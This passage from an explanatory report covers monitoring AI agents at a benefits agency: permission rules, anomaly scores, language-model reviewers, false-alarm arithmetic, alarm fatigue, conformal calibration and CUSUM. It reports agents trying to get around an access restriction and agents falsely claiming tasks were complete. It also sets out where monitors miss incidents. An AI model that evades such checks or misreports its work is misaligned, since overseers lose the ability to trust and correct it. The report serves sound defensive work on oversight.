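Besides using anomaly scores, an agency can judge a trajectory by checking it against fixed rules based on the agent's permissions, such as "no changes to claimants' records" or "no tool calls after a stop command". Alarms from these rules are easy to explain, because each one means the agent broke a specific rule. But the rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, and they can be checked only if the log contains the relevant facts.

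A third way is to use a language-model reviewer, which reads a trajectory and judges whether the agent kept to its task and permissions. Unlike a score based on counts, its judgement can take account of what the letter and the draft reply mean. Its training text probably included the idea that a former partner's address can be dangerous information, even if nobody at the agency wrote a rule about it. However, the reviewer needs the letter, the draft reply and a clear statement of what the agent may do. It can check the agent's claims against the database only if the agency gives it access.

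The table shows how the three methods would probably perform on the invented cases. The entries are inferred from the information each method uses, not from test results.

| Case | Permission rules | Anomaly score per session | Language-model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner's address in a draft | Alarm only if a rule links the record to the letter's writer | Low | Probably an alarm |
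| Eviction letter that never reached an officer | Alarm only if a program first identifies such letters | Low | Alarm possible if the reviewer's instructions mention the duty |
| Letter sent after a stop command | Alarm | Often low | Alarm only if the trajectory includes the command |
| Gradual growth in records opened | None while the access remains permitted | Low | Probably none |
| Widow with five records | None | High | Probably none |

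No column is enough by itself. Rules should come first, for actions that are always forbidden. Scores can then flag sessions that no rule covers, and a reviewer can read these and dismiss the ones with an obvious explanation, such as the widow's. But a reviewer that reads only high-scoring sessions will never see the former partner's letter, so the agency should also send it a random sample of the rest or, if the cost allows, every session.

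The gain from combining methods depends on how they are combined and whether they miss the same incidents. Suppose a score and a reviewer each find 60 per cent of incidents, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses. An agency that follows up an alarm from either would find 84 per cent of incidents. If it acted only when both raised an alarm, it would find 36 per cent but have far fewer false alarms. In practice some incidents are hard for every method to find, so the 84 per cent figure is too optimistic.

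A reviewer can also check an action before it happens. The Indian Express describes a design by METR, an organisation that researches AI safety, in which one model examines each proposed action and pauses the run if the action looks harmful. METR notes that this check can fail if the action lies outside the reviewer's criteria or never reaches the reviewer, if the reviewer misses it, or if the person who checks the alarm wrongly clears it.

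### OpenAI's reviewer of its own coding agents

OpenAI has used an AI reviewer on far more trajectories than any published test. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company ran the system for five months on tens of millions of trajectories from the coding agents its staff use. The latest version uses GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads each conversation after the session ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules. It assigns a category and a severity, and suspicious cases go to people.

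No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity, which is meant for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. With 20 million trajectories, that would be one moderate alert per 20,000, or about one a day at the benefits agency, which officers could easily handle. These figures come from OpenAI, and the published account includes no outside confirmation of them.

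The alerts were useful. One flagged an agent that received the message "Access is denied", tried several ways around the restriction, and eventually switched to an approach that complied with it. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged these attempts. Rewriting them made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. An anomaly score might also have flagged the session because of the repeated attempts, but it would not have shown that the wording of the instructions had contributed.

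The number of incidents the reviewer missed is much less clear. OpenAI reports that the reviewer flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but IT Brief UK does not give the number of reports. If there were 30, and they were a random sample of all incidents, a reviewer that missed 10 per cent of incidents would have only a 4 per cent chance of catching them all, so a perfect result would be fairly strong evidence of a lower miss rate. However, employees can report only what they notice, and they may well have missed the same subtle incidents as the reviewer. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure the miss rate on real work with confidence.

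The lack of alerts at the highest severity is therefore weak evidence that nothing serious happened. The system also did not cover a small share of traffic (less than 0.1 per cent), mostly in custom or local setups. That could be almost 20,000 of 20 million trajectories, and unusual setups may not carry the same risk as standard ones. The Hugging Face breach came several months later and involved agents in an evaluation, so it does not show that this reviewer failed.

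The benefits agency could not simply copy the arrangement, because OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's full written reasoning, while the agency gets only a summary from its supplier.

### Why reviewers can miss a false success

Reviewers did much worse in published tests on a different question. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists. The main dataset contained 9,876 trajectories of agents serving simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents failed in 1,730 of these, and 616 of the failures were false successes.

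Advani asked five language models to judge a sample of the trajectories, using five sets of instructions. The best combination separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.640, and came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's final message. Giving the same model the full task specification produced 0.632, so a lack of information about the task was not the main problem. Naagarajan and Streif, whose single reviewer did no better than chance, cite this as a broader version of their own result.

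The reviewer models seem to have relied on confident wording. When Advani compared cases where the agent falsely claimed success with cases where it admitted that it could not finish, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, much worse than chance. The reviewers usually gave the higher failure score to the agent that admitted it could not finish. This could be harmful in a benefits agency, where an agent whose request is refused should stop and tell an officer. A reviewer with this tendency would flag the agent that stopped safely and pass one that falsely wrote "address updated".

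Simpler detectors, which Advani trained on labelled examples using the frequency of words and word pairs, did better. The best-known version reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. In a second collection, AppWorld, coding agents worked with simulated email, shopping and payment apps and wrote no closing message. A detector that used only the sequence of calls to these apps scored 0.95, while the best reviewer scored 0.54. In many of the false successes in AppWorld, the agent read data, changed nothing and then reported that the task was complete.

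The comparison somewhat favours the detectors, because they were trained on labelled false successes and the reviewers were not. When Advani trained a detector on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower. Raising it to between 0.79 and 0.83 took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting. The five reviewers, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are older than the model that OpenAI uses, so Advani's results may not apply to newer reviewers.

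One of the paper's most striking comparisons is misleading. Advani reports that if people check the 10 per cent of trajectories with the highest scores, the detector finds 72 per cent of false successes and the best reviewer finds 13 per cent. But the published precision figures imply that about 7 per cent of the detector's test cases were false successes, compared with about 45 per cent of the reviewer's. When 45 per cent of cases are false successes, a perfect reviewer that flags 10 per cent of all cases can find at most 22 per cent of the false successes. The AUROC figures do not have this problem, and they still clearly favour the detector.

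These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because its reviewer looks for broken rules and ignored intentions, which often leave evidence in the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while a false success may be visible only in the database. An agent can also report a false success without exceeding its permissions, so the test does not directly measure how well reviewers recognise loss of control. The results do suggest that an agency should test a reviewer separately on each kind of failure it expects the reviewer to find.

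Combining the two methods helped only a little. A weighted average of their scores, 75 per cent detector and 25 per cent reviewer, raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. The detector takes about a millisecond per trajectory and the reviewer about four seconds. For a day's 20,000 sessions, the detector would need 24 seconds of computing and the reviewer a further 22 hours, though the agency could run many reviews at once.

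For important decisions, Advani recommends checking the agent's claims against the system it was supposed to change. At the benefits agency, a program could look for "address updated" in a draft reply and compare the address in the database before and after the session. In the telecoms tests, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the service, false successes made up 3 per cent of failures, compared with 45 per cent in the airline tests and 47 per cent in the shop tests. Advani does not claim that the checking caused the difference, since only one of the three settings let the customer check.

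## Sensitivity, false alarms and rare events

Rules, anomaly scores and reviewers can all miss an incident or flag a harmless session. False alarms are the harder error to manage because loss of control should be rare in a well-run service. Even if a detector seldom misjudges a session, almost all of its alarms will be false, and officers who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

### Four possible outcomes

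Suppose one in 100,000 of the benefits agency's sessions is a real incident, which means about one every five days. The detector finds 95 per cent of incidents and raises an alarm on 1 per cent of harmless sessions. All three figures are invented, and the last is generous, since Shukla's detector had a false-positive rate of 7.5 per cent at the same sensitivity. Over 100 days, the agency's two million sessions would divide like this:

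| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incident | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless session | 20,000 | 1,979,980 | 1,999,980 |
| Total | 20,019 | 1,979,981 | 2,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 19 of 20, or 95 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm, here 20,000 of 1,999,980, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 19 of 20,019, or roughly one in 1,050.

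People often confuse the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alarm, with the share of alarms that are false, which is 99.9 per cent in this table. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports false alarm rates above 95 per cent for systems that detect computer intrusions; these are evidently shares of alarms. A supplier who advertises "1 per cent false positives" probably means the false-positive rate, but the agency should ask.

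The detector would raise about 200 false alarms a day. An officer would spend longer on each one than on a routine check, because she has to open the records and decide whether the agent had a reason for what it did. At ten minutes each, they would take 33 hours a day, or the full-time work of more than four people.

### Why almost every alarm is false

Bayes' theorem gives the precision directly from the two error measures and the base rate, which is how common incidents are among all sessions:

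P(incident | alarm) = P(incident) × P(alarm | incident) / [P(incident) × P(alarm | incident) + P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless)]

For the agency, this is

0.00001 × 0.95 / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.01) = 0.00095

An alarm is still strong evidence of an incident. An incident is 95 times as likely as a harmless session to raise one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an incident by 95. But those odds start at 1 to 99,999, so the alarm raises them to only about 1 to 1,053.

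In a laboratory test where half the sessions were incidents, the same detector would have a precision of 99 per cent. If one session in 1,000 were an incident, about one alarm in 12 would be real. Precision differs between these cases because, like F1, it depends on how common incidents are.

Axelsson made this argument about attacks on computers in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, as many as the agency's tool-call record, and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms by then. All the published results that he classed as anomaly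 detection had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

For half of the benefits agency's alarms to be real, false alarms would have to be as rare as detected incidents. The false-positive rate would have to be 0.00001 × 0.95 / 0.99999, or about 1 in 105,000. The agency would then get one false alarm and one real one about every five days. Improving the sensitivity would hardly help, because even if a detector found every incident, only about 1 in 1,000 of its alarms would be real if the false-positive rate stayed at 1 per cent.

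More recent measurements show a similar imbalance. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied 115 million network alarms from an American supercomputing institute's security operations centre, the team that watches its computers for attacks. Only 0.01 per cent of the alarms were connected with a successful attack. Separate incidents were rarer still, because a single break-in can set off many alarms. After one attacker got into a database server, the server's password attempts and scans of other computers set off more than 1,000 alarms.

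### Moving the threshold

The agency can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more incidents. To see how quickly misses increase, suppose the anomaly scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of incidents follow the same curve shifted up by 3.97. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the same detection and false alarm rates as the detector above.

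| Threshold | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | False alarms a day | Incidents found in 100 days, out of 20 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 99% | 1,000 | 19.8 | 1 in 5,050 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 200 | 19 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 81% | 20 | 16 | 1 in 124 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 60% | 2 | 12 | 1 in 18 |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 38% | 0.2 | 8 | 1 in 3.6 |

Although this detector's AUROC is more than 0.99, it would find fewer than 30 per cent of incidents if its threshold were high enough for half its alarms to be real. In practice, harmless sessions usually include extreme cases, such as the widow with two surnames, more often than a bell curve predicts. The agency would then need an even higher threshold and would find even fewer incidents.

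Each row of the table is a point on the detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal. Both rates are 0 when the threshold is so high that no session exceeds it, and 100 per cent when every session does. Guessing produces the diagonal between these two points, because a detector that flagged a random tenth of sessions would find, on average, a tenth of the incidents. Axelsson also points out that an operator can reach any point on the straight line between two thresholds' points by choosing at random between the thresholds for each session. A sensible detector's curve should therefore never fall below the line between any two of its points.

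Most of the curve covers false-positive rates that the agency could never handle. On a plot 20 centimetres wide, a rate of 0.1 per cent lies 0.2 millimetres from the left edge, and the agency is choosing between points at about that distance or closer.

### How errors in single steps add up

Some detectors score every step, not every session, and their error rates look much smaller. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of steps and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a session of 50 steps is

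1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ = 4.9%

That would be about 980 harmless sessions a day. To keep the false alarm rate at 1 per cent of sessions, the detector could flag only about one harmless step in 5,000.

False alarms will probably not be independent. A complicated letter may cause five odd steps in the same session. At the same step-level rate, fewer sessions will then contain a false alarm, but those that do will contain more of them. In the extreme case, a detector flags either every step in a session or none, and a step-level rate of 0.1 per cent means that 0.1 per cent of sessions are flagged.

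Sensitivity can accumulate over steps too. If an incident involves four unusual steps and the detector has an independent 50 per cent chance of flagging each, it will flag at least one of them in 94 per cent of incidents. An agency comparing two products should therefore ask whether each supplier calculated its figures per step, per session or per day.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

If the agency knew what each error cost, it could calculate the best threshold. Let p be the probability that a session is an incident, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and no alarm has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The agency should raise an alarm when the second is larger, which means when

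p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The rule ignores the cost of dealing with a real alarm and assumes that an officer who reviews an incident always prevents the harm.

Suppose ten minutes of an officer's time costs $10 and a missed incident causes $50,000 of harm. Under the rule, an alarm is justified when p is above about 1 in 5,000, because 5,000 reviews at $10 each cost as much as one missed incident. A detector can therefore be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false.

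The rule has to use the probability that the individual session is an incident, since an average over all alarms can be misleading. At the 1 per cent false-positive rate, the average alarm has a 1 in 1,050 chance of being real, well above 1 in 5,000, but sessions that only just pass the threshold are much less likely to be incidents. With the bell curves above, the rule gives a threshold of 2.74, at which the detector finds 89 per cent of incidents and raises about 61 false alarms a day. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 would add almost 140 false alarms a day, costing about $1,400, and would find one more incident every 85 days, which is worth about $590 a day.

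*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) likewise describes reviewing computer security alarms as a cost-sensitive task, because a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation are not equally harmful. In a public service, however, both harms are hard to specify.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens to the letter before an officer reviews it. If the alarm stops a payent until then, the agency still loses only ten minutes, but the claimant may be unable to pay her rent, and that harm doesn't appear in the agency's accounts. If such a delay did an average of $200 of harm, the rule would justify an alarm only when the chance of a real problem was above about 1 in 240. The average alarm in the example would then justify a ten-minute review but not holding the payment.

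The harm from a miss varies even more. An officer can correct a wrong address in a minute, but a letter that reveals a woman's new address to a violent former partner could lead to her death. An average cost of $50,000 per miss describes neither case, and any average the agency estimated would depend mostly on a few very severe incidents. The agency also has some duties to claimants that it can't weigh against staff time.

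Managers can also apply the rule in reverse. If they decide that officers should review only sessions with at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of being an incident, they are treating one miss as about as bad as 5,000 false alarms. Any threshold implies such a ratio, whether or not anyone has calculated it, and writing it down lets claimants' representatives and auditors dispute it. The calculation requires a probability, however, and an anomaly score such as 7.6 isn't a probability. Converting scores into probabilities takes many known incidents, which the agency doesn't have.

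### How many incidents the detector misses

The agency can measure its false-positive rate quickly, because it handles thousands of harmless sessions every day. Its sensitivity is much harder to establish. Suppose staff stage 30 incidents and the detector finds all of them. If the true miss rate were m, the probability of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

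A detector that misses almost one in ten incidents could therefore still catch all 30. The agency would need 59 staged incidents without a miss to show 95 per cent sensitivity with the same confidence, and 299 to show that the detector misses less than 1 per cent.

At one real incident every five days, collecting 59 would take about 300 days, and the agency would know only about those that were discovered. Reading a random sample of sessions without alarms would also be impractical, because only about one in two million would contain a missed incident. At five minutes per session, officers would need about 165,000 hours on average to find one.

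Staged incidents are therefore the practical option. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a way to stage them in a security operations centre: inject synthetic attacks and check whether the analysts identify and investigate them correctly. Its experiment compared two configurations that differed in how many irrelevant alarms the analysts saw. A benefits agency could do the same by adding staged sessions to the officers' normal queue, which would test the officers as well as the software.

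But real incidents may not resemble the ones that designers think to stage. Axelsson discusses an evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which the detection rates of intrusion detectors fell sharply on new attacks. Those products looked for known signs of attack, so an anomaly detector's detection rate might fall less. The benefits agency has the same problem if the person who tunes the detector also writes the test incidents. It would be better to have people from outside the team write them, and to keep some secret until the final test.

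Evidence from real attacks is scarce but suggests that misses can be common. Yang and colleagues had reports on 11 successful attacks from the years their alarm data covered, and the network alarms could not have revealed four of them. With so few cases, the true share of successful attacks that these alarms could not reveal could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 69 per cent. The institute also had other sources of alarms, which may have caught some of the four.

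### Alarm fatigue

The calculations so far assume that an officer recognises a real incident whenever an alarm leads her to one. Alarm fatigue is the decline in attention and judgement that follows a long run of mostly useless alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, proposes three measures of it: the share of alarms that nobody investigates, the false-positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds what the organisation can tolerate. The benefits agency could measure the fall in accuracy by running staged sessions at the start and end of the day.

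Experiments suggest that rarity also harms performance. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study by Dutt and colleagues in which volunteers judged simulated intrusion alarms. One group trained on a set where 52 per cent of the alarms were real, and another on a set where 12 per cent were. In a later test with 32 per cent real alarms, the first group found more of the threats and made fewer false accusations. At the agency, fewer than 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real. If four officers shared the queue, each would get very little practice, seeing a real incident about once every three weeks.

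The volume of alarms is a separate problem. The nine-member security operations centre that Yang and colleagues studied received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alarms a day, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020 onwards. About 49 per cent were benign triggers, meaning that the detector correctly identified the activity it was designed to find, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for that activity. At least another 27 per cent were failed attacks.

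Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found the same pattern in *99% False Positives* (2022). The 21 practitioners they talked to attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. The widow's letter is an example. Her agent did open five records, so a more accurate count would not remove the alarm, but information about why it needed all five might.

Even a sensitive detector is of little use if nobody acts on its alarms, as two cases illustrate. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, reported in 2025 on an intrusion at a large federal agency. The attackers got in on 11 July 2024. Four days later, security software detected one of their tools on a server, but the agency did not notice the alarm and discovered the intrusion only after further alarms on 31 July. In Australia, the privacy regulator alleges that the health insurer Medibank did not act on alarms in 2022, before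 an attacker took 520 gigabytes of data. According to court documents cited in iTnews' *Medibank allegedly missed EDR alerts before data breach* (2024), up to six weeks were lost. Neither account establishes that staff overlooked the alarms because they were tired of them.

All of this evidence comes from computer security. Officers who check an AI agent's letters may find the work more varied or duller than monitoring network addresses. An agency would have to measure its own staff's performance to know.

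### Grouping and ranking alarms

One remedy is to group alarms that have the same cause. If a software update makes 150 sessions look odd in the same way, an officer can examine a few of them and close the group. One of the 150 could still be a real incident, so the officer should first check that the sessions share a cause and not just an alarm message.

Ranking keeps alarms separate but sorts them, and officers start at the top and work down until their time runs out. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method that many security teams already use. It scores each alarm between 0 and 1 on five characteristics and takes a weighted average. These are the severity set in the detection rule, how many alarms occurred on the same computer at around the same time, how many different kinds of alarm these included,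 how rare that kind of alarm is, and how irregularly it occurs.

Across eight datasets, the combined ranking had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. Uetz and colleagues tested it on each dataset using weights derived from the other seven, so the result does not come from tuning on the test data. In the dataset with the lowest proportion of real alarms, 44 of 9,186 alarms were real. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, while ranking by severity alone would have placed about 29 there. In another dataset, 51 of 1,819 alarms were real, and the top tenth contained 50 of them, compared with about 8 for severity alone.

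These are impressive results, but about 95 per cent of the alarms in the top tenth of the first dataset were still false. If ranking worked equally well at the benefits agency, officers could read 20 alarms a day instead of 200, and about one in 108 of those would be real. It may work less well there, because the most useful characteristic for ranking was the variety of alarms within an hour. An attacker who breaks into a company takes many steps and sets off many detectors, whereas an agent that puts one wrong address in a letter might set off only one alarm.

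Ranking alarms by rarity did no better than chance on average, which is a concern for anomaly detection. It worked almost perfectly on one dataset (AUROC 0.99) but put real alarms near the bottom on others, including one where 98 per cent of the alarms came from the attack and rare alarms were therefore mostly harmless. Yang and colleagues were more optimistic about rare patterns in their own data. These results concern the rarity of alarms rather than of the behaviour behind them, but the disagreement suggests testing rarity locally before giving it much weight. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) adds that ranking by frequency works poorly against attackers who use a system's legitimate commands.

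The method's best version needs alarms from both before and after the one it is scoring, so each score is delayed by about half an hour. Using only earlier alarms avoided the delay but lowered the average AUROC to 0.75. Only one dataset contained a real company's ordinary activity, and even there the attack was simulated. Uetz and colleagues did not test whether analysts felt or performed better with ranked alarms.

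When grouping and ranking don't reduce the queue enough, staff may switch off the alarms that annoy them. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression and skimming by severity among the habits that fatigue produces, and warn that they create blind spots. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) argues that exceptions made to silence alarms accumulate and persist in detection rule sets. An officer who exempts all letters about foreign pensions after a week of false alarms may leave a gap that nobody remembers two years later. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date.

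### A second check before an officer sees the alarm

A language model that reviews the flagged sessions first would shorten the officers' queue. Suppose it forwards 90 per cent of real incidents and 5 per cent of false alarms. False alarms then fall from 200 to 10 a day, which officers can review in less than two hours, but overall sensitivity falls from 95 to 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90). About one in 60 of the remaining alarms is real.

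The reviewer's 5 per cent false-alarm rate must be measured on sessions that the detector has already flagged. The harmless sessions among them are the strangest of the day, and a reviewer that wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary sessions may wrongly flag 30 per cent of these. Officers would then receive 60 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 350 would be real. For half of the officers' alarms to be real, the reviewer could pass on only about one in 1,170 of the detector's false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer raised few alerts, but the company could not measure how often the reviewer missed real cases.

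A second check can also dismiss real incidents. The reviewer in the example would dismiss 190 false alarms a day and, roughly once every 53 days, a real incident. Officers who read ten of the dismissed cases each day would probably miss it. They would learn more by sending staged incidents through both checks and counting how many each one misses. For filters of this kind, Ndichu and colleagues recommend reporting how much the queue shrinks at a fixed miss rate, and testing on data from a later period than the training data. They also caution that few studies in their survey provide evidence from real operations.

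Another option is to wait for more evidence before responding, though the agent may do more harm in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses this approach as a "waiting-time" policy.

### Conformal calibration

Thresholds such as 5 standard deviations are rules of thumb, and the false-positive rate that results from them depends on the shape of the data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents software for an alternative called conformal calibration. The agency sets aside n harmless sessions that it did not use to build the baseline, and scores them. It then converts the score of each new session into a p-value:

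p = (1 + number of calibration sessions with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

Suppose four of 999 calibration sessions score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the agency raises an alarm whenever p is at most 1 per cent, no more than 1 per cent of harmless sessions will trigger one on average. This holds for any kind of score, whether or not it follows a bell curve, as long as new harmless sessions come from the same distribution as the calibration sessions.

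With n calibration sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so a low false-positive rate requires a lot of data. For a rate of 1 in 105,000, the agency needs about 105,000 calibration sessions. It handles that many in just over five days, but it can't have people read them all, and on average about one would be an incident. If that incident had the highest score in the set, a new session would have to score even higher to raise an alarm. The detector would then be less sensitive, and no increase in false alarms would reveal the problem.

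Conformal methods can also aim to keep the share of a batch's alarms that are false below a chosen level. The usual procedure was published by Benjamini and Hochberg in 1995. The agency would sort one day's 20,000 p-values from lowest to highest. To keep the expected share of false alarms at or below 50 per cent, it would find the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than k × 0.5 / 20,000, and raise alarms on the k sessions with the lowest p-values. If only one session raised an alarm that day, its p-value would have to be at most 1 in 40,000.

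The 50 per cent is an average over many days. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) criticises existing methods for mainly controlling this average rather than the share of false alarms in a particular batch. This matters at the agency because about four days in five have no incident, so every alarm on those days is false. The average stays low only because many days have no alarms.

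Conformal calibration does not make the detector better at telling incidents from harmless sessions. It gives no guarantee about sensitivity, and its guarantee about false alarms fails when harmless behaviour changes, for example after an update to the language model or the annual change in benefit rates. The agency would have to collect new calibration sessions after each such change.

The guarantee also limits only the overall false-alarm rate across harmless sessions, so the rate for one kind of letter can be much higher. Suppose 5 per cent of letters are complicated, and the detector flags 15.25 per cent of these and 0.25 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is 1 per cent, as guaranteed, but a claimant with complicated circumstances is 61 times as likely as other claimants to have her letter flagged. Calibrating the two groups separately would equalise the rates, but the agency would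 need enough complicated letters to do it, and the higher threshold for those letters would make it easier to miss an incident among them.

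## Detection delay and what an alarm should trigger

A detector calibrated to limit false alarms can still raise a true alarm too late. Detection delay is the time, or the number of steps, between the start of an incident and the alarm. The delay the benefits agency can accept depends on what it can still prevent. If the agent drafts a reply that reveals a woman's address, an alarm half an hour later is soon enough, provided the draft is still waiting for an officer. If the agent opens a medical file it has no right to see, only a check before the request can keep the text from the supplier. A detector is therefore "real-time" if it raises the alarm while somebody can still prevent the harm.

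### Before an action, between steps or after the session

In the log extract at the start, the agent took about 4.4 seconds per step, so a 50-step session would last about 3 minutes 40 seconds. The table assumes that a language-model reviewer takes four seconds per check and that the agent waits for each result.

| When the check runs | What it can still prevent | Added waiting per session | Computing per day |
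|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | Any harmful action | 200 seconds | 1,111 hours |
| Before two consequential actions | Those two actions | 8 seconds | 44 hours |
| Every ten steps | Later actions in the session | 20 seconds | 111 hours |
| After the session | The release of drafts, and repeats in later sessions | None | 22 hours |

Checking every action would nearly double the length of a session, but a quick first filter makes the checking much faster. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for the company's coding agent. For each risky action, a model first gives a yes-or-no verdict, and it reasons at length only if that verdict is to block. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through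 from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Anthropic used the same idea in classifiers that look for policy violations in a model's output. They ran a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the suspicious part, which cut the extra computing from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

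If the agency checked all 50 steps with a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent per action, it would wrongly block at least one action in 18 per cent of harmless sessions, assuming independent errors. With two checks per session, it would do so in 0.8 per cent, or about 160 sessions a day. Anthropic exempts file reads and searches because they change nothing. The benefits agency couldn't exempt every read, since opening the wrong record can itself be harmful, but it could exempt searches of guidance and reads of the record of the person who wrote in.

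Checks between steps do not prevent all harm. With a check every ten steps, the agent takes up to nine more steps after the first bad one, and 4.5 on average. Liu and colleagues designed TrajAD so that when it finds an anomaly, the software halts the agent before the next step, restores the state before the error and lets the agent try again. Restoring an earlier state works for a draft reply but not for a letter already in the post. It also requires the detector to identify the right step, which TrajAD did only about half the time. Simple statistics need little enough computation to be updated continuously. The detector that Shukla tested added less than 3 per cent overhead to the work it monitored.

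OpenAI's reviewer of its own coding agents belongs in the last row of the table. It finishes within 30 minutes of a session's end, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If the benefits agency's agent works eight hours a day, another 1,250 sessions will end in that half-hour. A faulty update could affect all of them, although officers could still hold back the drafts. In the 2026 incident at an Australian government statistics portal, the delays lasted weeks.

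### Adding up weak evidence

A single refused request means little, and by the time an officer notices a pattern the session may be over. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up weak evidence as it arrives:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(p₁ / p₀))

Here p₀ is the probability of the latest event in normal operation, and p₁ is its probability after the change that the agency wants to detect. The log-likelihood ratio, log(p₁/p₀), is positive when the event is more probable after the change than in normal operation, and negative when the reverse is true. S starts at 0 and cannot fall below it, so a long quiet period does not build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold, h.

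Suppose the permission system normally refuses 2 per cent of the agent's steps, and the agency wants to know quickly if this rises to 20 per cent. A refusal adds ln(0.20 / 0.02) = 2.30 to S. Any other step adds ln(0.80 / 0.98) = −0.20, so about 11 ordinary steps cancel one refusal. With h = ln 10,000 = 9.21, four refusals in a row reach the threshold. In the suspicious session from the worked example, where the agent was refused three times and then searched a shared folder, S rises to 6.91 and falls to 6.30 by the end. This doesn't trigger an alarm because this version of the test treats the use of the new tool as an ordinary step.

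After the change, S grows by an average of 0.20 × 2.30 − 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.298 per step. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. The average delay is roughly

h / 0.298 = 9.21 / 0.298 = 31 steps

or a little over two minutes at the agent's pace.

The threshold also limits false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^h steps on the average time to a false alarm in normal operation, which is 10,000 steps here. The false alarm rate in this example would be lower than this bound implies, at about one in 150,000 steps, or six or seven in the agency's day of a million steps.

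| Threshold h | Refusals in a row that reach it | Average delay | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 10,000 = 9.21 | 4 | 31 steps | At least 10,000 steps |
| ln 1,000,000 = 13.82 | 6 | 46 steps | At least 1,000,000 steps |

The higher threshold makes the guaranteed time between false alarms a hundred times longer but adds only 15 steps to the detection delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of that time. Under the test's assumptions, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for any given limit on false alarms, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023).

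CUSUM has an advantage over a simpler rule that raises an alarm after three refusals in a row. At the normal refusal rate of 2 per cent, the simpler rule would raise a false alarm about once in 128,000 steps, which is slightly worse than CUSUM with the lower threshold. At 20 per cent, it would take an average of 155 steps to raise an alarm, five times as long as CUSUM. The simpler rule is faster only when the agent repeats a forbidden request without a break.

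### What breaks the calculation

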